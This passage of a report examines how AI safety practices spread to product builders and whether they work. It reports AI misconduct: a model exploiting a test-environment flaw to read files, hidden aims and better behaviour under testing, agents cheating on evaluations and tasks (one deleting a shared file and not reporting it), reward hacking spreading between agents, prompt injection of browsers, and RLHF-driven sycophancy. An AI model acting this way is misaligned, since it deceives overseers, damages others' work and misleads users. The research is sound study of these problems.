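Recent training recipes still use human preferences, sometimes indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, keeps an RLHF stage but takes all its scores from a published reward model and collects no new human ratings. *Thomson* (2026) uses DPO partly to teach a research agent good habits, such as looking things up before answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 confirms that the company still pays workers to choose between answers. Most model providers depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want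 From AI?* (2026), but they disclose little about how they use it, so outsiders can't measure its share of training.

### Written principles

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and they don't record why someone preferred an answer. In late 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces many of the comparisons with a written list of principles, called a constitution. For example, if a user asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, the model drafts the letter, is told to criticise the draft against a principle such as avoiding threats, and then rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The reward model is trained on these choices instead of human ones, with the same loss function.

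Constitutional AI came directly out of safety research, but it also saved time and money. A developer who wants different behaviour can edit a written principle and generate new comparisons, instead of briefing contractors and waiting for their ratings. Anthropic drew some of Claude's principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and later added one about respecting disability rights.

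Laboratories now publish longer documents about how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI released its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution has grown from a list of principles into a text that explains the reasons for them. Lambert argues that these documents help developers as well as the public. If a product refuses a customer's request, its developer can check whether the laboratory intended the refusal. The team building the clinic's booking assistant could look up how a model is supposed to handle medical questions before choosing it.

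Safety researchers introduced the practice of producing training data directly from a written description of what a system should do. They did not invent the written description itself. Software engineers write specifications, social media companies write rules for moderators, and Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors detailed written instructions.

A company that publishes a document describing how its model should behave has adopted the practice only in name unless the document affects training. Anthropic reports that it aimed the later stages of Claude Fable 5.1's training at the values in its constitution. According to Lambert, Amanda Askell, a lead researcher on Claude's character, has also said that the company uses the constitution in supervised training. But outsiders can't tell how hard a company tries to follow its document. Lambert points out that one company might work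 hard to follow a mediocre document while another barely tries to follow an excellent one. Publication at least lets people compare a model's behaviour with what its designers wanted.

### Evaluations and red-teaming

Testing software before release is much older than the AI safety community, and machine learning researchers have long compared models on benchmarks. Safety researchers helped extend these tests to cover how a model behaves as well as what it can do.

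The InstructGPT team tested its models with tools from several fields. One was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Jacob Hilton, one of its creators, also worked on InstructGPT. Another was RealToxicityPrompts, which came from researchers in natural language processing. The team scored the results with Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments.

Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how someone would use the answer. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant to give. People can answer these questions more consistently, and a company can more easily act on the results, but narrow questions miss harms that depend on context.

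A product team can build an evaluation from a set of inputs, a way to score the outputs and a pass mark. The clinic team might collect 200 patient messages, including 40 that describe emergencies, and require the assistant to recognise all 40. A person or another model could score the replies. After rewriting the assistant's instructions or switching to a cheaper model, the team could rerun the evaluation and find out within minutes whether anything had broken. Software engineers call this a regression test, and it would be useful even to a team that didn't care about AI safety. Adoption is still uneven, as most of the agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set.

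The safety community's influence is clearest in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic concluded before release that its new model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as the previous model, and limited the less restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers. By Anthropic's own account, evaluations helped determine what it released, which counts as effective adoption.

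Companies still have to interpret the results. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic released it anyway and reported that the safety instructions in its own chat product improved the answers. Developers who build on the model with different instructions can't count on the same improvement. When tested on running online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. The company called this result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people.

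Red-teaming began in military exercises, where one group plays the enemy, and computer security specialists took it up to find weaknesses in networks. AI researchers had adapted it to language models by 2022. A team agrees on which harms matter, and then people or other models try to make the model produce them. Developers fix the failures they can and add them to the evaluation, so that they will notice if the same fault returns. The immediate appeal for a product team is finding embarrassing failures before customers do.

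Anthropic pays workers for this kind of testing and also brings in outside organisations. One external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in the test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but reported it publicly.

### Guardrail models

Some guardrails are AI models. An influential example is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta released with its weights in December 2023. It reads a user's message or an assistant's reply, labels it safe or unsafe, and names the type of harm from a list that the developer can change. The clinic team could run such a model twice for each exchange, first to catch abusive messages and then to check whether the reply contained medical advice. The team would not need to retrain the main model or have access to its weights.

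The idea of filters comes mainly from content moderation, in which online platforms use software to find abusive posts. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT as the first use of its alignment research in a product, it promised to "continue" filtering unsafe outputs and monitoring for misuse, so it evidently had filters already. Safety researchers have mostly extended filters to new dangers, such as help with weapons, and studied how people get around the filters. Limits on what an agent can access come from computer security.

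The main drawback of filters in a product is that they block harmless messages. If a service receives 10,000 messages a day and ten are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop nine harmful messages and about 100 harmless ones. About 92% of blocked messages would be harmless. Anthropic accepts some of these errors and says that Fable 5.1's filters will block some legitimate cybersecurity work while it improves them.

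These mistakes can affect some groups more than others. *Whose Safety?* cites studies in which toxicity filters, or training to make models less toxic, harmed users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A company that looks only at its filter's overall error rate could miss this.

Guardrails also let a company sell the same model as different products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so one can be offered to everyone and the other only to approved specialists. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to keep improving its filters, though it doesn't guarantee that they will withstand determined attackers.

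### How products changed safety research

Products also influenced research. *Whose Safety?* used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers increased from 34 (0.5% of all papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The table shows how their topics changed, with approximate paper counts calculated from the percentages.

| Topic | Share of safety papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
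|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding models | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (417) |
| Agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (8) |
| Attacking or constraining models | 18% (6) | 60% (770) |

Work on attacking or constraining models includes red-teaming, filters and alignment training such as RLHF. *Whose Safety?* links its growth to the release of chat models, which gave researchers something to attack and repair. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT became popular, which fits this explanation.

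The falling percentages are poor evidence that researchers abandoned older topics, because the 2020 figures rest on so few papers. Agent foundations stayed at a handful of papers while the field grew almost fortyfold, and interpretability grew enormously but more slowly than the rest. The study also leaves out preprints, workshops and online forums, so it may miss much of the theoretical work. The figures are still good evidence that the research added since 2020 is mostly closer to products.

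Safety researchers have taken up the problems of AI products but rarely study those products in use. Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, while 94% relied on automated scores. Papers that dealt directly with catastrophic risk, covering control, deception by models, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk, made up only 1.3% of the total.

*Whose Safety?* mainly argues that the field defines safety in a way that leaves out harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers it covered named Black communities in the abstract, and only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Some of this gap exists because the study normally counts social bias as an ethics topic. But of all 254 papers that focused on race, whichever field they belonged to, only three used safety terms to describe racial harm. A product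 team that borrows all its tests from safety research may therefore never check whether its assistant works equally well for different groups.

### Why these methods suited builders

All four methods had what Rogers called a relative advantage, and builders could recognise it without expecting a catastrophe. RLHF gave customers answers they preferred, and written principles made a model's behaviour easier to change. Evaluations let teams update products with more confidence, and filters let them adjust the behaviour of a model they couldn't retrain. Each method avoided the usual disadvantage of a preventive innovation, whose only benefit is that something bad doesn't happen.

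The methods also fit into work that builders already did, such as training models, writing specifications, testing software and moderating content. A company could try them on one model or product first. OpenAI, for example, offered early versions of InstructGPT for more than a year before making it the default. A team can also see within a day which answers people prefer, which tests fail and which messages a filter blocks, although it may never know whether it prevented a serious harm.

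The methods differed much more in how hard they were to use. A developer can add a ready-made filter fairly easily, but RLHF was difficult and expensive, and many open developers did without it until DPO provided a simpler method. Most downstream developers avoided this difficulty because they used a model that a laboratory had already trained.

These four successes can't show that Rogers's attributes caused the adoption. A fair test also needs practices that safety researchers recommended and builders mostly ignored.

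## Which safety practices have not spread, and why?

Interpretability audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, safety cases and independent testing before release remain largely confined to frontier laboratories and specialist evaluators. Product teams have good reasons to leave interpretability audits and dangerous-capability tests to the companies that train the models. They have weaker reasons to skip safety cases and independent testing, because a product can fail in ways that no test of the underlying model would reveal.

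### What agent developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had published about 30 AI agents by 31 December 2025. They chose these from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose agents that could act with little supervision and that either had a large following or came from a prominent company. The 30 include chat assistants such as ChatGPT Agent, browsers that click through websites for the user, such as Perplexity Comet, and business platforms such as HubSpot's Breeze.

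The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents. Eight of the fields concerned safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk the developer had evaluated, the results of its safety tests, testing by outsiders, benchmark scores, schemes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. Developers evidently publish much less about safety than about other aspects of their agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (about 8%).

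Business platforms had the most gaps (66% of safety fields), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%). The difference between business platforms and browser agents is too small to matter. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge press release about the same project, gives slightly different counts, in which browser agents have the most gaps.

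A developer may have followed a practice even if its field is empty. The researchers wrote "None" when they confirmed that something was absent and "None found" when they searched and found nothing. They used only public information and did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, and only four companies made substantive comments. Companies can also test a product without disclosing much. HubSpot, for example, had a security firm try to break into Breeze but published neither the method nor the results.

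Some of the 135 gaps may be good news. The researchers knew of incidents or security concerns for only eight agents. If they marked the other 22 "None found", those 22 gaps mean only that the researchers knew of no problems with those agents.

The Index also did not count tests of the underlying model alone. Staufer and colleagues looked for tests of the agent with its tools, memory and instructions, so a company that built on a thoroughly tested model could still have an empty field. Only four agents met this standard: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even that count is generous, because the entry for Claude Code relies on a section about agents in the system card for the model Opus 4.5, and elsewhere the paper counts only two agents with their own system card. The project's website, AI Agent Index, lists 13 of the 30 agents at the highest levels of autonomy,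 so at least nine of those had no published safety tests of the agent itself.

The Index leaves out specialised products, such as the clinic booking assistant, and most small companies. Small companies have fewer people to write documentation, so they probably disclose less, but the Index doesn't show how much testing they do.

### Interpretability audits

An interpretability audit looks inside a model for problems that don't show in its answers. For example, an auditor might find a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model deceives someone, then suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. An audit requires the model's weights, enough computing power to run the model many times, and interpretability specialists.

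The best-known public examples come from Anthropic. In an experiment published in 2025, the company trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods including interpretability, searches of the training data and carefully chosen questions. The fourth team failed, but it could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would. Later that year, while assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company suppressed patterns inside the model associated with recognising that it was being tested. The model then sometimes behaved worse, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look slightly better behaved than it was.

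A ten-person team that rents a model over the internet can't do any of this. A team using an open-weight model could try, but it would learn little about the faults its product is most likely to have. If a booking assistant keeps moving the wrong patient's appointment, the team can find out why much more quickly by reading the assistant's conversations. An audit is most useful when a model might be hiding something, but it can't establish that a model is hiding nothing. The teams in Anthropic's experiment had an easier task than a real auditor, because Anthropic had deliberately given the model a problem for them to find.

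### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do if someone tried to use it for serious harm, or if it acted harmfully without being told to. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also covers manipulation, strategic deception and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers.

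These tests can take a lot of work to set up. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a new practice network called Zero Energy. Its designers planned its defences against likely attacks and did not plant a way in, so a model had to find a real weakness by itself. Both models solved it. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the results show what the models can do but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

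A ten-person product team would struggle to test whether a model could help with an attack, and would gain very little from doing so. The team would need experts in weapons or hacking, a secure place to work, and a version of the model without safeguards. If it found that the model could help, it couldn't retrain the model, and withdrawing its own product would hardly matter because attackers could use the same model elsewhere. But a team that fine-tunes a model or hosts an open-weight one may have weakened or removed protections, so it should at least check that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

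Specialists are also still working out how to trust the results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Some of these tests ask a model to find hidden text by exploiting a security flaw, so a model that gets the text by a shortcut can seem better at hacking than it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of cybersecurity tests tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and that GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1%. The US standards agency NIST wants evaluators to develop shared methods for finding and preventing such cheating.

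### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers must state a claim and then explain why the evidence supports it, whereas a test report can list scores with no explanation of what they prove. Nuclear operators write safety cases, and David Robinson, who used to write safety reports at OpenAI, wanted AI companies to work with similar rigour.

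In 2024 the researcher Joshua Clymer and three co-authors described four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make to show that a system is safe. The developer could argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, or that it would behave well even though it could do great harm. For much more advanced systems, the developer might eventually rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had already proved trustworthy.

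Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it would review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 contains many parts of a safety case, including sections on capabilities, possible threats and safeguards, but a safety case also has to connect these parts in an argument that a critic can check.

A small team could do this without access to weights or much computing power. Suppose the clinic team wants to claim that its assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. Its evidence is that the assistant recognised all 40 emergency messages in its evaluation. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of a perfect score is:

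P(no misses in 40 messages) = (1 − m)⁴⁰

An assistant that misses 7% of emergencies would still get a perfect score on 40 emergency messages about 5% of the time (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the evidence doesn't support the claim. To have 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the team would need to test the assistant on about 300 emergency messages without a miss, and those messages would have to resemble what patients actually write.

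Writing the argument down would expose this problem before launch. The team could then collect more messages or change the product so that any message mentioning a symptom goes to a nurse. With that change, the team would still have to show that the assistant notices symptoms, but not that it can judge how serious they are. For a small team, finding a safer design like this may be more valuable than the finished document.

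The danger with safety cases is that people who want to launch a product will write a persuasive case for launching it. Unless someone else looks for the flaws, safety cases could easily become another practice that builders adopt in name only.

### Independent testing before release

Independent testers need access to a product while its developer can still change it, time in the launch schedule, and permission to report what they find. Staufer and colleagues documented outside testing for only three of the 30 agents (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and found no information for 23. Even publicly reported testing may not have happened before release. AISI published its cyber results two weeks after OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card, but the dates alone don't show when AISI did the testing.

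The largest projects are far beyond a small company's budget. The security startup Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long public contest with AISI in which people tried to make agents misbehave. Of the 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, about 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The prizes alone cost $171,800.

A ten-person team could instead pay one experienced tester for a few days, which would probably help more than any of the other three practices. The people who built the clinic assistant know how they expect patients to use it, so an outsider is more likely to try a message like "I'm the practice manager, please cancel all of Thursday's appointments". The tester needs only a copy of the product with invented patients, not the model's weights.

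### Which explanations fit the evidence?

Builders might not adopt a safety practice because they see no benefit in it, lack access to it, can't afford it, consider its methods immature, haven't heard it explained clearly, or don't believe the threat is real. The best-supported explanation varies by practice.

| Practice | Best-supported explanation | What else may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability audits | No access to weights | Immature methods and little benefit for ordinary faults |
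| Dangerous-capability tests | Little benefit to a product team | No access to a model without safeguards, and cost |
| Safety cases | Immature methods, especially the lack of an agreed "safe enough" | Poor communication and shortage of staff |
| Independent testing | No visible benefit, because few buyers seem to demand it | Cost and launch schedules |

Lack of access is the easiest explanation to establish for why some safety practices have not spread. A product team could find interpretability fascinating and still be unable to use it to audit a model whose weights it can't obtain. Rogers's five attributes miss this barrier because they all concern how people perceive an innovation.

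Cost matters, since downstream developers in the survey by Gao and colleagues named a shortage of staff as their main obstacle. But it can't fully explain the lack of independent testing at the large companies in the Index, which already pay for other kinds of outside scrutiny. Of the 30 agents, 25 had documented compliance with some recognised standard, mostly for security and data protection, and 18 had a scheme for reporting vulnerabilities. Only five disclosed any internal safety results. The most likely reason for the difference is that business customers rarely ask how an agent behaves when someone tries to mislead it, but they do ask for security certificates before they buy, so a company can see when a certificate helps it win a contract.

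Poor communication is most plausible as an explanation for why safety cases haven't spread, because a small team could write one and most published work on them concerns catastrophes. An engineer who reads about systems capable of taking over the world may not realise that the same method would help with missed emergencies. Most developers in the survey by Gao and colleagues admitted to gaps in their knowledge, but that doesn't show which practices they would have used if they had known more. Their lack of suitable benchmarks is more relevant to safety cases, because a team can't argue that a product is safe enough without a way to measure its safety.

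Industry researchers in Field's survey leaned towards thinking catastrophic risks overstated, which may reduce enthusiasm for dangerous-capability tests. This scepticism is a poor explanation for the absence of the other practices, because they also help with harms that product developers worry about, such as leaked customer data. Developers who rent a model also have little access to its weights, whatever they believe about catastrophic risk.

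Comparing frontier laboratories with product teams can't show how much belief in catastrophic risk affects safety practices, because the laboratories have more worried staff and also more money, access and expertise. A better study would compare product teams of similar size that use the same model but disagree about the risk. If the worried teams did no more independent testing than the others, disbelief would not be holding such testing back.

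### Can product teams leave safety to the model's provider?

Many developers rely on the company behind their model to have handled safety, and for some practices they are right to do so. Outside China, nearly all the agents in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. One careful test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon serves every product built on that model. If thousands of product teams repeated the test, they would waste money and spread dangerous knowledge to many more people. Leon Staufer, who led the Index, told the University of Cambridge that this shared dependence creates opportunities for safety evaluation and monitoring. He also warned that a decline in one model's safety could affect hundreds of agents.

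The argument is weaker for ordinary misbehaviour, because models differ widely even within one family. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and never reported it. The table shows selected results, with the figure for Gemini 4 Neon taken from Gray Swan's page and the rest from Faisal's article.

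| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. One Gemini model cheated nearly eight times as often as the other, though Google made both. A product team that switches models to save money could end up with a much less reliable agent without changing provider. Nine agents in the Index let the customer choose between models from different companies, so the developer may not know which model's safety it is relying on.

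Small differences in the table mean little because the scores are imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average cheating rate of 62.8% depends on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, so its rate on a team's own tasks could differ. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest.

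A single ranking also doesn't cover every risk. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting it, although OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails might reasonably choose a different model from a company whose agent writes code. The tracker lets a small team benefit from independent testing with little effort, provided the team looks at the risks its own product faces.

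The same model can also behave very differently depending on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on groups of agents using six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting a cheat did not remove its influence, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A provider that tested each agent alone would miss most of this behaviour.

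Other settings seem to produce much less cheating. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted a test-cheating trick in a software project, marked it as approved, and ran Claude Code on the project 200 times. None of the runs removed the trick, but none copied it either, so the true copying rate for that task is probably below 1.5%. Mawer attributes the contrast with Vaid's result to the rules for accepting work, not to the presence of a cheat in the code. One engineer's test of one product can't establish that, but it shows that a small team can check its own agent in its own setting.

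Tools and permissions create risks that a model doesn't have by itself. An agent can destroy only what it has permission to change or what it can reach through a gap in its restrictions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which 622 (17.2%) involve destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, a language model sorted them, and people rarely post about an agent that worked properly, so the collection can't show how common such failures are.

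Perplexity's Comet browser is a clearer example. It carries out tasks on websites with few chances for the user to intervene, and security researchers found in 2025 that a malicious web page could give it commands. Staufer and colleagues found research by Perplexity on defending against such attacks, but no published safety evaluation of Comet. A model's provider can train it to resist hidden instructions, but only the browser's maker can decide whether the agent may open a user's email while reading an unfamiliar web page.

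Staufer and colleagues point out that a business platform can't anticipate every way its customers will use it, while the customers can't inspect the underlying model. Each company can therefore assume that another has covered a risk. Providers are the right people to audit a model's internals and test whether it could help someone build a weapon. But only the product team can check whether a patient's message could make the clinic assistant cancel someone else's operation. The team must repeat that check whenever it changes the model, tools or permissions.

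## Do safety practices still make systems safer once builders adopt them?

Builders can adopt a safety practice in good faith and get much less safety from it than its inventors hoped. This usually happens when people work towards something easier to produce than safety, such as a higher score or a click on "approve". It has happened with benchmarks, RLHF, documentation and human approval of agents' actions. Sometimes builders noticed and changed the practice, and there is a little evidence that the changes helped.

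### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If a company's new model scores ten points higher on a truthfulness test, the company may have worked on truthfulness, or it may simply have trained a larger model that knows more. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to tell the difference. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

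They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relationship and −100% the reverse order.

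| Benchmark (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs: avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy: not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP: lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability is about as high as the one between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Among 26 models, a correlation this high means that a model's ranks in truthfulness and capability typically differ by four or five positions, compared with more than ten if the rankings were unrelated. A company could therefore expect a better TruthfulQA score just from training a more capable model.

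The test is still useful, because customers benefit from a truthful model however it came about. But the score alone is poor evidence that anyone did safety work. Ren and colleagues found that around half the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They suggest that researchers focus on problems that greater capability alone won't solve. Biological weapons are an obvious candidate, since more capable models have more knowledge that could help someone make one.

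A benchmark's scoring formula can matter as much as its subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Yet the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, and lower is better. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and calibration when they measured calibration by Brier score, but only 20.1% when they used a measure that isolates calibration.

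One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the work, reasonably objected that newer models tend to be more capable and their developers have also had more safety research to draw on, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if neither caused the other. The choice of models could also change the result. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for working out which problems will persist.

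Later work supports the worry about the choice of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which were unsafe. The correlation between general knowledge and correctly recognising safe records was 0.85 among the first nine models, but 0.16 among 20. Knowledge still correlated strongly (0.71) with a measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, so a link with capability remained.

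Wang and colleagues also found that a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69 on R-Judge's main score, higher than five of the 21 real models scored. Rankings varied between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising safe records. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model can look safe. A developer might well choose a different model depending on which score they used.

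Safety scores can reflect more than capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safety made agents considerably less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. But a benchmark also needs some connection to what happens in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass rates, which ignore how often a situation arises and how much harm a failure causes.

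The review's data on one older model, Claude 3 Haiku, illustrate the problem. The model refused 98% of test requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content. But in a collection of real conversations, sexual requests were more than 100 times as common as self-harm requests. Multiplying the frequency of each type of request by the share the model didn't refuse gives about one answered self-harm request per 100,000 queries, against about 900 for sexual content. (The review's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match the review's formula.) The self-harm answer might still be the more urgent problem, because it could lead to a death.

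### Was developing RLHF a mistake?

RLHF, which trains a model on people's choices between answers, is probably the alignment method builders have adopted most widely. Some safety researchers think its inventors should not have developed it. Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after ChatGPT came out.

Christiano mainly argues that researchers have to build the simple version of a method before they can improve it. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in what might go wrong later. Christiano did expect problems, because people can't always judge an action's consequences and a model might behave well until nobody could correct it. But the more ambitious remedies he had in mind also involve learning from a costly evaluator.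 Constitutional AI partly supports his argument, since Anthropic kept the reward model and changed who compared the responses.

Critics reply that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT did as much to speed up AI as $10 billion of extra investment.

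Christiano thought ChatGPT took off mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment only partly supports this, because raters usually preferred the RLHF model to one trained on examples alone. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, as a product that was "economically unviable" without RLHF, but he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

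Christiano's and Habryka's estimates were closer than they first seemed. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that its release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and that his own work from 2017 to 2020 brought it forward by a few days. Habryka expected the extra money to matter more because much of it would go directly into building AGI. These are guesses by two well-informed people, and they can't be tested.

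Christiano also argued that other people would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. Another commenter pointed out that the same would then be true of its safety benefits. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is true, but it applies equally to the harms. His argument is therefore a reason to discount both the benefits and the harms of RLHF, not just the harms.

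Critics also worry that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid answers that look bad to raters but leaves bad answers that look good. Christiano replied that without RLHF, companies would have used cruder patches, not deeper solutions. He also warned against counting every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment, and builders' experience with models that flatter users suggests he was right.

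### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that RLHF can turn a slight bias among raters into a large change in behaviour.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and before RLHF the model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. Raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.2 points in the reward model's scores. If training works perfectly and every agreeing answer has the same advantage, the new rate of agreement is:

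new rate = p × e^(g/β) / (p × e^(g/β) + 1 − p)

Here p is the old rate, g is the gap in scores, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With p = 0.2, g = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the new rate is about 65%, so a bias that a company could easily overlook in its rating data more than triples how often the model endorses the false belief. The formula also predicts less sycophancy if raters prefer corrections. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in the reward were common and predicted which way a model's behaviour would drift.

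*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can fix this. That seems too strong, because raters who checked the facts would make different choices. Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that lowers the scores of answers that agree with the user just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. Developers would still need a reason to apply the correction and a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses a false belief.

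Builders may lack a reason to make models less sycophantic, because people like sycophantic models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic one became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The researchers measured intentions, so the effect on behavior could be smaller.

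OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

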